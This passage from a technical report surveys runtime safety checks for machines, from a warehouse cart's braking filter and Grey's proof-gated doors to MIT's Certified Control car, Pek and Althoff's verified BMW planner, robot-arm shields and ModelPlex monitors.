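The cart's spare distance, h = d − v²/(2b), can serve as its barrier function. It changes at the rate −v − vu/b, so the condition becomes u ≤ b(γh/v − 1). With the wall 1.5 metres away, v = 2 m/s and b = 2 m/s², the spare distance is 0.5 metres. If γ is 5 per second, the largest permitted acceleration is 2 × (5 × 0.5/2 − 1) = 0.5 m/s². The filter would reduce a command of 1 m/s² to that limit. If the spare distance falls to zero, the condition requires u ≤ −2 m/s², which is full braking.

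The controller's original command would have been safe here, since accelerating at 1 m/s² needs only 1.3075 metres. A larger γ would have allowed it, but the condition holds only at the instant the filter evaluates it, and the drive then keeps the command for a whole cycle. With γ = 10, the filter permits up to 3 m/s². After a tenth of a second at that acceleration, the cart is moving at 2.3 m/s with 1.285 metres left, and it needs 1.3225 metres to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.4 m/s. Engineers can correct for this, for example by using the whole-cycle formula from the braking proof, but the textbook inequality does not include such a correction.

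#### Shielding

Shielding, a method from research on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, replaces the formula with a table that a computer works out beforehand. Suppose the cart's distance from the wall is a whole number of cells and its speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step the controller can change the speed by one or leave it alone, and then the cart moves. A cart with no cells left and a speed of 2 will crash because it can only slow down to 1, so the computer marks that state as lost. It then marks every state in which all choices lead to a crash or a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. This example has no other lost states.

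The finished table lists the permitted actions for each state. With two cells left and a speed of 1, the cart may hold its speed or slow down, but the shield blocks speeding up because that would bring the cart into the lost state. If forklifts are moving around, the computer must also assume they will make the worst possible moves.

At run time the device only looks up an entry in the table, which takes almost no time, and the learning software can experiment freely within what the table permits. But six quantities with a hundred possible values each already give a trillion states, so the method suits small problems or very coarse descriptions of large ones.

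#### Filters on robots

Several groups put barrier-function filters on humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes experiments on TOCABI, a robot with 33 joints. The robot performed tai chi movements with limits on where its hands could go, and it had to avoid obstacles while a person operated it remotely. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot's motion, and the researchers tested whether its protection still holds under the robot's full dynamics.

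A safety filter depends on its information about obstacles as much as on its mathematics. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares how recent systems get this information. One filtered a person's remote control of a Unitree G1 humanoid using obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset, and another assumed that the shape of the surroundings was already known. The switching robot has its own depth camera. Its filter exempts the target the operator has selected, because a robot that avoids every object can't operate a switch. This makes the operator's selection part of the trusted base, since the filter no longer keeps the robot away from an object selected by mistake.

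*Can I join you?* (2026) uses a barrier filter for groups of humanoids in which a person steers one robot and software steers the others. The filter recalculates at fixed intervals, holds each acceleration until the next update, and corrects only the autonomous robots. The paper describes the result as a safety intervention rather than a guarantee against collisions. That description also fits many filters that people loosely call provably safe.

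*CBF-RL* (2025) describes a way to train a robot to work without a safety filter. A humanoid learned to climb stairs while a barrier filter corrected its actions and the training rewarded safe ones, and it kept the safe behaviour after the filter was removed. The argument for this approach is that a robot with a permanent filter may never learn the constraint itself. The approach may well produce a better robot, but with no filter checking its commands, safety depends on an unverified neural network, a situation that filters and proofs are both meant to avoid.

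Filters also have practical faults. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering, in which corrections switch rapidly on and off, and the heavy computation that some methods need to work out which states the system could reach. Engineers can avoid this computation by preparing simple tests in advance, but the tests become too cautious when the formula behind them is restrictive.

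### Doors that open on a proof

Work on rules about permission led to devices that check real proofs. *Proof-carrying authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) describes a framework for deciding who may use a computing resource. Its logic is so general that no procedure can settle every question in it, so the computer guarding the resource can't always work out whether to allow a request. Checking a proof is simple, so users must send one with each request. *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web* (Bauer, Schneider and Felten, 2002) applied the idea to web pages.

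Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, used proofs to control office doors. Bowers, Bauer and colleagues describe the hardware in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*. Each door had an electric strike, the part of the frame that releases the latch, and a small computer to control it. A user's smartphone contacted this computer over Bluetooth and received a statement to prove, which included a nonce, a number the computer used only once. The phone assembled a proof, sometimes with help from other people's phones, and the door opened if the proof was valid.

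An example from Bauer, Garriss and Reiter, in *Efficient Proving for Practical Distributed Access-Control Systems*, concerns a machine room that Alice manages for her department. To open door 1, Bob's phone must prove that the department says to open it. It can use four signed statements:

- The department gives Alice authority over door 1.
- Alice gives a group called "machine-room" authority over door 1.
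- Alice says that Bob speaks for this group.
- Bob says to open door 1, and includes the nonce.

The last two statements imply that the group says to open the door. Adding the second statement gives "Alice says to open it", and adding the first gives "the department says to open it", which is what the door requires. A signature scheme would only check the four signatures, while the proof also shows that the signed statements together give permission to open the door.

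Charlie, who has no statement from anyone, can't complete such a proof. His phone sends a request for help to Alice's, which works out what new statement would be enough. A straightforward search for all the ways Alice could help took over five minutes on a Nokia N70, a smartphone of the time. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter cut the time to find the most common options to two seconds. Their software worked out chains of authority in advance and put off any step that involved asking a person or another phone until it had determined that the step would be useful.

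Almost all the difficulty was clearly in finding a proof rather than checking it. In a prototype by Bowers and colleagues, a desktop computer took about 50 milliseconds to check a proof with ten signed statements, and another 45 to check the signatures. The search was timed on a different machine and a different problem.

The same prototype handled a rule that a door can't enforce by checking each proof separately. Alice is out of town and wants to let Bob into her office once, to borrow a book. Her signed statement is easy to copy, so it could be used in any number of proofs. The prototype therefore used a separate computer that keeps count and has to approve each use. A rule about a total, such as a number of visits or litres of a chemical, needs a shared record as well as a proof checker.

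#### The field trial

*Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes a plan to cover over 65 doors and about 150 people. The published accounts don't describe a deployment that large. In 2007, after more than a year of use, the system guarded about 35 doors and computer logins on two floors, and over 35 people used it daily.

Bauer, Cranor and colleagues followed 19 users of Grey, a smartphone-based access-control system, in *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system* (2007). Bauer's *Smartphone-based Access Control* reports that the trial lasted a year and recorded 19,500 requests, with active users averaging 12 a week. Five people opened their offices almost exclusively with Grey, and three gave away their keys. Some used it in unplanned ways, such as unlocking the door for a visitor without getting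 up.

The problems had little to do with logic. Several people stopped using Grey regularly after a single failure at a bad moment. *Smart Phones* (Vega, 2009) mentions a user whose requests fell from 28 to 7 after Grey left them locked out. When a colleague was slow to answer a request, the person at the door often concluded that the system had broken. Users complained that Grey was slow, although it took about as long as a key. People also avoided features they didn't understand, and chose a worse method of sharing access if they could predict what it would do.

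Missing rules also caused delays. Garriss (2008), in *Efficient, Usable Proof-Construction Strategies for Distributed Access-Control Systems*, points out that someone who should have access can be locked out because nobody wrote the permission down. He used patterns in the access logs to find such gaps before they stopped anyone. A proof-gated cart would have a similar problem when a harmless command has no proof because the model leaves out an ordinary fact, such as how far a particular pallet sticks out.

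Bauer, Cranor and Reeder (2008) compared the access rules people wanted with the ones they had, and found that Grey still matched their wishes more accurately and more securely than keys did. Khasymski (2009), in *Smart Phones*, reports that Grey was too strict in 13 of 244 cases, while physical keys had the further weakness that people hid spares where others could find them.

All these proofs concerned permission. Grey's logic had no terms for the door's position, a person standing behind it or a fire in the room, so an authorised user with a valid proof could still open the door into someone. The door needed neither a model of the physical world nor a state estimate, the parts that make a proof-gated cart difficult, because the proofs were about signed messages and a nonce that the door's own computer had generated. Grey does show that an actuator can wait for a formal proof in daily use,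 although people could still get in with door keys.

### When a proof is worth having

The warehouse cart doesn't need proofs, because its drive can apply the braking rule faster than it could receive a proof. The same is true of speed limits, maximum temperatures and virtual fences. Even a DNA synthesizer doesn't need proofs if it makes only sequences on an approved list.

Complicated rules don't always need a proof for every command either. Suppose an AI system spends a week proving a theorem that covers every situation the cart can meet. Once the engineers have checked the theorem, they can store its formula in the drive, which then acts as a filter with an unusually good formula. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex generates formulas like this from a verified model. Proving general theorems in advance is the sensible plan for a cart that gets ten commands a second, but it makes the drive work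 much like a filter.

Sending a proof with each command is worthwhile when the evidence is different each time and the device couldn't find it alone. Ciliberto and colleagues make this distinction between their Airlock and a policy engine, which is software that decides by itself whether to allow an action. A policy engine can enforce only rules that it can decide on the spot, while the Airlock can enforce any precise statement because the agent does the reasoning. Their example of a total budget with no limit on individual payments isn't the best one, since a filter could add up the payments just as easily.

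A proof is more useful when the claim is that a way out exists. The cart's fallback is to brake, so checking that it can still be safe after a command takes one formula. But a cart that stops in front of a moving forklift isn't safe, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. In these cases, a command is safe if some sequence of later commands avoids every collision, and somebody has to find that sequence. If the cart must cross the paths of 20 vehicles and can pass in front of or behind each one, there are over a million combinations. Good planning software won't try them all, but it may take an unpredictable amount of time, which is awkward in a 100-millisecond cycle. The drive only has to compare the cart's path with the 20 others to check a plan that someone else has found.

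*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar division of labour. Normally the baseline controller in a Simplex system must be simple enough to verify in advance. This architecture replaces that verification with checks while the system runs, so the baseline can be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks fly groups of simulated F-16s, and the checks provably prevent collisions even though the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The device still checks commands with its own fixed calculation, so this is a filter, but most of the intelligence has moved into parts that nobody needs to trust.

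Proof gates also have a weakness that filters don't. A proof checker can only accept or reject a command, while the barrier filter reduced a commanded acceleration of 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s² and the cart kept moving. In the Airlock, a rejected agent gets the reason as an error message and can try again. That works for a hotel booking, but a moving cart may have no time for a second attempt. A controller that sends no proofs, out of malice or because its connection is down, can also keep a proof-gated cart standing still. A cart with a filter could carry on with whatever simple commands it can check.

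A drive could combine a safety filter with proofs. It would check every command with a cautious filter that needs little computation, and accept a command the filter refuses only if a valid proof came with it. Routine driving would then need no proofs, and the controller would have to produce one only for unusual manoeuvres that the filter can't confirm are safe. Nobody seems to have built exactly this, although researchers have designed a car in which the main controller has to justify its actions to a small, separate checker.

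## Can a car be made to need a certificate before it drives on?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute built a small car that needs a certificate before it drives on. Their design, Certified Control, puts a monitor between the main controller and the parts that move the car. To drive on, the controller has to send the monitor a certificate, which is a selection of sensor readings that supports the decision. If the monitor rejects the certificate, a simpler controller brings the car to a safe stop, according to the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

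The car was a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled model, and the certificate was not a formal proof. The researchers proved in advance that certain readings rule out an obstacle, and the monitor only checks that it has received such readings. This resembles the plan to store a general theorem in the drive and check only the numbers in each cycle. But the braking examples took the distance to the wall as given, while Certified Control requires evidence that the road is clear.

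### Why not an ordinary monitor?

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) starts from the difficulty of showing that a self-driving car is safe. Such cars would have to drive 275 million test miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do, and any change to the software would invalidate the evidence. Verifying all the software is no easier. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years. AI provers have made that kind of work less laborious, but perception, the part that interprets sensor data, has no precise specification to verify against, because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian.

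A Simplex system doesn't solve this, because its decision module needs to know where the obstacles are, which leaves perception in the trusted base. The obvious remedy is to give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues considered this and decided against it, because they want a monitor to have three properties:

- It is verifiable, meaning small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
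- It is tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when driving on would be dangerous.
- It is sensitive, meaning that it prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

A monitor can be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. One argument is that being both requires perception too complex to verify.

Falling snow makes it hard to check that the road is clear. A LiDAR scanner fires laser pulses and times the reflections, so a reading of 30 metres in some direction means that nothing solid stood in the way for 30 metres. Snowflakes also reflect the pulses. A simple monitor might brake when 10 percent of the points are closer than the stopping distance, but it would miss a motorcycle that covers fewer than 10 percent of them. A threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle would make the car stop in heavy snow on an empty road. A program that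 tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve the problem, but somebody would have to verify it.

Certified Control leaves the job of filtering out snow to the main controller, which does not have to be trusted. The controller picks out the readings that show a clear road, and the monitor only has to check them.

### What the monitor checks

A certificate contains the proposed action, some signed sensor data and, where needed, an interpretation of that data, such as the position of the lane lines. The researchers implemented one action, driving straight at the current speed. The sensor signs its readings so that the controller can select among them but not invent any.

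For the LiDAR certificate, the monitor imagines a rectangle as wide as the lane and as tall as a vehicle, standing across the road at the stopping distance. It extends or shortens the line from the scanner to each point until it meets this rectangle, and then makes three checks:

- **Distance:** no point is closer than the stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach both edges of the lane, and the rows reach from bottom to top.
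- **Density:** neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than a fixed limit.

Suppose the rectangle is 96 metres away, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour, and neighbouring points can be at most 90 centimetres apart. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, five evenly spaced points per row are enough. A tall obstacle in the lane that is closer than 96 metres and more than 90 centimetres wide can't fit between two neighbouring points, so it must block the line from the scanner to at least one of them. The pulse along that line would bounce off the obstacle, the reading would be shorter than 96 metres, and the distance check would fail. Closer obstacles block more of the scanner's view, so narrower ones can be caught, down to 45 centimetres at 48 metres.

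Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from the project, considers how a faulty or malicious controller might try to hide a mailbox. If the controller includes any points on the mailbox, the distance check fails. If it leaves them all out, the gap fails the density check. If it sends only points from the clear part of the lane, the spread check fails. Invented points would have no valid signature.

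Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code performs these checks correctly. The central lemma states that no segment longer than the limit fits between neighbouring points on a line. They confirmed it with Z3, an automatic solver, for every number of points from 3 to 99, and a short written proof covers any number of points.

The lemma covers only a line, but a lane also has height. The paper calculates the height of the tallest obstacle that could go unnoticed as the row spacing plus the distance a point may stray from its row. That is slightly too low, because points in the lower row can stray down while points in the upper row stray up. With rows 50 centimetres apart and 5 centimetres of leeway, the gap can reach 60 centimetres, not 55. The mistake is easy to correct, but it is in the informal step of applying the machine-checked lemma to the road.

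The 2021 paper also lists the minimum distance and the largest permitted gaps among the contents of the certificate. If the controller chose these numbers, it could allow gaps as wide as the lane, and the monitor's check would be correct but useless. Letting a controller write its own obligation carries the same danger. Richmond's monitor avoids part of the problem by storing the distance and the lane size itself, and a real car's monitor would also have to store the largest permitted gaps.

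### Confetti and cables

The model car carried a Velodyne scanner with 16 rows of lasers. To imitate snow, the researchers dropped confetti in front of it. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. The researchers also hung cables in front of the car to stand for fallen branches, and altered the controller so that it discarded them as snow. This left gaps in the certificate, so the monitor rejected it.

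These tests show that the mechanism works, but they give no error rates. Richmond describes them as "two data points", one on each side of the line between accepting and rejecting. The car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the monitor always assumed top speed.

The final monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of the controller's lines, and the program that builds the certificate for only 98. But the controller used no machine learning, and a real car's perception software would be vastly larger. A previous draft of *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, reports an earlier monitor with 82 lines, which had to sort the points itself. The final version requires the controller to send the points in order, which removes the sorting work and Python's sorting function from the trusted base.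 The hand proof covers this final version, but the car ran the earlier one.

The car's scanner did not sign its readings either. In Richmond's simulation, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret key and a hash function. RSA, a standard public-key method, took 506 milliseconds, about ten times as long as the scanner takes to produce a new scan. A signature keeps the controller from altering readings undetected, but it does not stop a mirror on the road from causing false readings.

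### Is the certificate needed?

Falling snow is a weak example, because a monitor that received the whole scan could handle it without a certificate. It could discard every point closer than the stopping distance, whether the point came from a snowflake or a wall, and run the density check on the rest. The small holes left by snowflakes would pass, but the large hole left by a wall would fail. This monitor would almost always accept whenever the controller could find a good certificate, since extra distant points only narrow the gaps. It would need no snow filter, and no signatures if the scanner sent it the readings directly.

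Here the controller mainly reduces the amount of data the monitor has to check. In Richmond's measurements, it cut a scan of more than 25,000 points to about 70, and the monitor's time fell from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds, but the controller's own time rose by about as much. A new scan arrives only every 50 milliseconds, so even the slower monitor was fast enough. Jackson and colleagues call their checks "not especially novel" and see the advance in how they divide the work.

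*Perception Simplex* challenges the argument more directly. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the monitor its own obstacle detector, a conventional LiDAR algorithm that separates the ground from anything rising above it. They prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. Engineers can use that result and the car's braking ability to calculate a safe top speed. The monitor doesn't need to distinguish trucks from pedestrians, which removes much of the complexity that Jackson and colleagues worried about.

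But the proofs assume that nothing in the air disturbs the laser. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a scanner that reaches 75 metres in clear air would reach 75 centimetres in dense fog. They leave recognising such conditions to other methods. So a verifiable monitor with its own perception is possible in clear weather, and a density check can handle snow. The case for certificates is stronger where the controller has to recognise something, such as lane lines.

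### Certificates for lane lines

The lane certificate contains a signed camera image, two curves that the controller has identified as lane lines, and image-processing settings. The monitor first checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on an American freeway. It then uses standard image processing to check that the curves match bright lines or edges in the image. The monitor is 325 lines of code, including library calls. The lane-finding network in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, has about 26 convolutional layers and 7 fully connected ones, and nobody knows how to verify it for this purpose.

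On recorded drives with openpilot, the monitor caught several moments when openpilot had misplaced the lane lines, though it corrected itself within a few seconds each time. The monitor also rejected correct lines when the paint was faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which the researchers considered too slow for a real car. The controller also supplies the image settings, so a faulty controller could make the test easier to pass.

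The image alone also can't show whether a line is on the road. In dashcam footage of a Tesla that nearly hit a concrete barrier, a streak of sunlight along the barrier looks like a lane marking. The researchers therefore added LiDAR points on the supposed lines, and the monitor checked that the points lay at ground level. When the researchers put one line of tape on the floor and the other on a raised platform, the lane looked plausible in the camera image, but the monitor rejected it.

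This check requires the ground's location, which is much harder to find than to check. Richmond's controller sometimes took more than 20 seconds to find the ground, while checking its evidence took about a millisecond. The method works only on flat roads, where a car needs it least.

### What a valid certificate can miss

The LiDAR certificate rules out only obstacles that are both wide enough and tall enough. A pole can stand between two points in a row, and the arm of a car park barrier can lie between two rows. Richmond notes that a limit of 90 centimetres at 96 metres would reveal a car but not a motorcycle. Moving the points in each row closer together would reveal narrower obstacles, but the rows are harder to change because the scanner's lasers are fixed. The rows on the model car's scanner are 2 degrees apart. At 96 metres that is a gap of about 3.4 metres, which is taller than most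 cars, so a real car would need a scanner with many more rows.

The certificate also doesn't identify objects. A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same hole, so the monitor stops the car for both. Stopping for the bag is unnecessary and can be dangerous. Comparing several scans might help, since only the bag would flutter, but the monitor judges each certificate without any record of earlier ones.

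Checking one moment at a time also leaves out movement. A lane that is clear for the whole stopping distance isn't safe if a truck is about to cross it or a car is coming the other way. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding crossing-traffic rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework for how much room vehicles must leave one another. The monitor would then need evidence about speeds as well as distances.

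### Successors on rails

Few projects have directly followed this design, and the clearest examples concern trains. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied it to German shunting signs, which tell a driver whether to stop or proceed. Three of these signs show the same pair of shapes at different angles. A neural network finds and identifies a sign, and the monitor checks that the picture contains two shapes of similar size at the angle expected for that sign.

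On 28,283 generated images, the monitor cut one network's false detections from 3,545 to 3, but it also cut the correct detections from 26,790 to 22,831. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds. The researchers had not yet verified the monitor's code.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues then connected the checker to a simulated train. Without any protection, the network kept reporting stop signs that weren't there, so the train stayed safe but barely moved. One remedy was a shield that used a map of the signals to ignore signs in the wrong places and stop the train if an expected signal was missing. With this shield, 82.8 percent of 500 runs were free of dangerous situations. Adding the certificate checker reduced this to 63.0 percent, even though the checker had rejected every false detection.

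This happened because the checker also rejected many correct detections, including stop signs. Rejecting a real stop sign removes the train's reason to brake, whereas Jackson's car brakes whenever its monitor rejects a certificate. A certificate therefore has to support the decision to go on, so that the vehicle stops when evidence is missing. Gruteser and colleagues also tried exempting stop signs from the check, which brought the figure back to 80.4 percent, still no better than the shield alone.

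### Cars that drive with a single neural network

According to Jackson and colleagues, one fundamental limit is that the controller's design must allow a logical argument for its decisions. An end-to-end driving system uses one trained network, or several trained together, to turn camera images and other inputs into a planned path, and may contain no such argument. The industry has since moved towards these systems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues, still lists safety assurance while driving as an open problem. No one appears to have published a working certificate of Jackson's kind for an end-to-end car.

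The closest recent work uses the explanations that some driving networks now write for their plans. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia that produces a short explanation with each planned path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". They judged 150 pairs of explanations and paths by hand. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they mentioned something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead when that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 had a path that didn't match. About 27 percent of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of the others.

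A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, but an explanation can't serve as a certificate because it contains no sensor readings that a small program could check. Yu and colleagues' monitor relies on another AI model to compare the explanation with the path, and it gives frequent false alarms. Reading the network's internal signals instead may not help much. In tests on an end-to-end planner, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that monitors using those signals did worse in some comparisons than monitors given only the car's motion, planned path and driving command.

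However, the network may not have to supply the evidence itself. The LiDAR certificate shows that a stretch of road is clear, however the car's path was chosen. A separate, untrusted program could take the network's planned path, pick out LiDAR points that cover it and send them to the monitor. This would require a LiDAR scanner, which many cars with end-to-end systems don't have, and it would protect only against collisions with objects the scanner can detect. The car might also stop unnecessarily because the program can't find the evidence for a safe path.

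## Should the proof cover one command, a planned path or the whole controller?

Jackson's car needed a new certificate for each short stretch of driving. A proof can also cover several seconds of planned motion, or the whole controller, in which case engineers check it once before the machine goes into use. A wider proof gives the checker more time, but whoever writes it has to allow for everything that could happen while the proof applies.

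### One command at a time

Suppose the warehouse cart's drive required only a proof that the cart won't touch the wall during the next control cycle. The cart is moving at 2 metres per second, the wall is 1.05 metres away, and the controller proposes holding that speed for one cycle, a tenth of a second. The cart would travel only 0.2 metres, so the controller can prove that it won't touch the wall. The same proof works for the next four commands, which leave the cart 5 centimetres from the wall. No proof exists for a sixth command, so the drive brakes at 2 m/s², and the cart hits the wall at about 1.95 m/s.

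After the first command, the cart could no longer stop in time, because it needs a full metre to stop. The proof for a single command must therefore show that the command leads to a recoverable state. The braking formula expresses this requirement for a wall.

Moving traffic makes it harder to say which states are recoverable. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, give a recursive definition in which a state is safe if the vehicle can get from it to another safe state without a collision. In practice, engineers start from states that are easy to prove safe, such as following another car at a sufficient distance. Any state from which the vehicle can reach one of these without a collision is also safe. From other states, a collision may be unavoidable even though none has happened yet.

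Working out every safe state takes a lot of computation when other vehicles are moving, but the controller only has to send one escape path with each command. The drive then checks the next cycle and the escape path together, so in traffic the proof for one command covers a short path.

### A planned path

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed set-based online verification, which checks paths while the vehicle is driving. In the version Pek and Althoff describe for cars, any planner can propose the path, including one based on machine learning. Planners usually choose paths that avoid where other road users will most likely be. The verifier instead calculates every place that each of them could lawfully reach at each moment. In the group's tests, other cars could accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and pedestrians could move at up to 2 m/s.

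These regions grow quickly, and a car that had to keep its whole path clear of them would hardly move in town. So the verifier looks for the last point on the path from which the car can still escape, whatever other road users lawfully do. From that point it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that brakes the car or steers it into a neighbouring lane. The car may follow the proposed path only up to this point, and only if such a manoeuvre exists.

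The manoeuvre also has to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Behind another car, that means keeping a distance of at least

v²/(2a) − w²/(2c) + vδ

where v is the car's own speed, a its braking deceleration and δ its reaction time, and w and c are the speed and deceleration of the car in front. The formula applies when the car in front can brake at least as hard. With the test settings of a = 4 m/s², c = 5 m/s² and δ = 0.3 seconds, a car doing 12 m/s behind one doing 10 m/s needs 18 − 10 + 3.6 = 11.6 metres.

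A car can sometimes swerve around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. With the same settings, a car doing 12 m/s needs 21.6 metres to stop behind a stationary obstacle, but only about 14.8 metres to move into the next lane, if that lane is free.

The safety argument is an induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each planning cycle it either gets a new verified path or keeps following the old one, which ends in a fail-safe manoeuvre. That manoeuvre still works because the verifier already allowed for everything other road users might lawfully do.

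#### Tests on a BMW

Pek and Althoff built a prototype into a BMW 7-series and ran 127 driving experiments, in all of which the car stayed safe. In one, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side, and they put a foam car in the lane. The verifier let the planner drive until the last safe moment, then stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car. In a second experiment, the BMW swerved to avoid a simulated vehicle that cut in and braked, and in a third it swerved to avoid a foam pedestrian that stepped into the road. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds respectively, on a processor they had slowed to 1.2 GHz.

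These were simple scenes, so the researchers also recorded people driving a 17-kilometre route near Munich in afternoon traffic and ran the verifier on the recordings. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which the verifier approved the driver's course in 6,056 of 6,157 checks, or 98.4 percent. Pek and Althoff reviewed the 101 rejections by hand and found that the situation was unsafe in about 47 of them, usually because the driver was too close to the car in front.

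The other 54 or so were false alarms, which is about two a minute. Most happened because the verifier didn't account for right-of-way rules, so it had to allow for, say, an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path. A single car that turned into a parking area outside the map caused about seven of the false alarms. The longest unnecessary manoeuvre would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 percent. Nobody was relying on the verifier during these drives, so they show how often it would interfere but not how well it prevents crashes in real traffic.

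The guarantee covers only situations in which other road users obey the law. A driver who runs a red light can still hit the car, and the researchers claim only that the car won't cause a collision. The model therefore includes the wording of the traffic law, along with the speed and acceleration limits.

#### From a filter to a proof gate

The BMW's own computer did all of this work, so in this report's terms the system is a runtime filter. It could become a proof gate with a fairly small change, which is to make the untrusted planner send a fail-safe manoeuvre with its path. The car would still have to predict what other road users will do and check that the path and the manoeuvre stay clear of them, but it would no longer have to search for a manoeuvre. In the city recordings, prediction took an average of 20.1 milliseconds and planning the fail-safe manoeuvre took 16.1.

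The change would also allow more kinds of planner. Pek and Althoff ruled out machine learning for the fail-safe manoeuvre because the software that plans it has to be auditable and fast enough every time. If a small program checks every manoeuvre, the planner no longer has to be auditable. About a quarter of the false alarms happened because the optimization software failed to find a manoeuvre, and a better planner might have found one.

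#### Robot arms

Robot arms can usually stop within a fraction of a second, so their paths can be very short. In *Reachable Sets for Safe, Real-Time Manipulator Trajectory Design*, Holmes, Kousik and colleagues (2020) did much of the calculation before the arm starts, working out which positions each joint can reach during a family of movements that all end in braking to a stop. While the arm is running, their planner combines these sets of positions, compares them with the obstacles and picks a movement that avoids collisions. In simulation the arm never crashed, and the method also worked in real time on a physical arm.

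*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applied the group's method for cars to a robot arm that works near people and has a learned controller. If the software can't verify a new braking path, the arm follows the last one it verified.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) develops this into SARA shield, which permits some contact. In each 6-millisecond control cycle, the shield takes one step of the intended movement and adds a complete stop along the same path. It then calculates where the arm and each part of the person's body could be until the arm has stopped, assuming that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 m/s. The step is safe if the arm can't reach any part of the body in that time, or if its energy is too low to injure the parts it could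 reach.

The energy limit depends on whether the arm could clamp the person against something. For a sharp edge touching a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be clamped and 0.375 joules if it is free to move. Earlier methods often had to assume that clamping was possible everywhere.

The researchers recorded six people doing tasks such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated how the arm would respond. The shielded arm covered 92.6 percent of the distance it would have covered without the shield. A rule that stops the arm whenever someone is within 1.17 metres of its base allowed 6.8 percent, and an earlier verified method that avoids all contact allowed 59.2 percent. On a real arm, the shield allowed 93.7 percent and the earlier method allowed 55.9 percent. A check took 0.41 milliseconds on average, and no contact force in the tests exceeded its limit.

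The proof assumes that the system can measure the person's pose within a known error and delay, that the arm follows its commands within a known error, and that the person doesn't actively move into a painful collision. It also assumes a limit on the person's speed. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.0 m/s from the same safety standard, but a quick grab can be faster than either figure.

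The 2026 version replaces the worst case with a learned prediction, from camera images, of where the person will move. The predicted regions are 7.6 times smaller by volume, so the arm stops less often, but the guarantee is now statistical. The researchers put the risk at no more than 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which just meets the numerical limit for the safety level that designers of collaborative robots commonly aim for. This estimate holds only if people move as they did in the test data and spend about 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace.

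### A whole-controller proof that becomes a monitor

Engineers can also prove a controller safe once, before anyone uses it. But the controller they can prove safe is usually a simple mathematical model, while the one they want to run is a large program that nobody can verify. Mitsch and Platzer designed ModelPlex to connect the two.

The model permits a range of actions, such as "if there is enough room, choose any speed up to the maximum, and otherwise stop", and the safety theorem covers all of them. ModelPlex checks whether the model permits each command from the real controller. If it does, the theorem applies to that command. A theorem prover turns this check into the monitor, an arithmetic formula over the sensor readings and the command, and proves that the model permits any command that satisfies the formula.

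A theorem about a model doesn't apply where the model is wrong, so ModelPlex also produces a formula that tests whether the latest readings of the surroundings are consistent with the model. If they aren't, the machine switches to its fallback, which is provably safe only if the difference between the model and reality stays within some bound.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extended the method to the program that actually runs. Their example is a small robot that drives towards obstacles. In the model, V is the maximum speed and ε the longest time between two decisions, and the robot may drive only if the distance d to the obstacle is at least εV. Otherwise it must stop. The monitor for a new speed v⁺ is essentially

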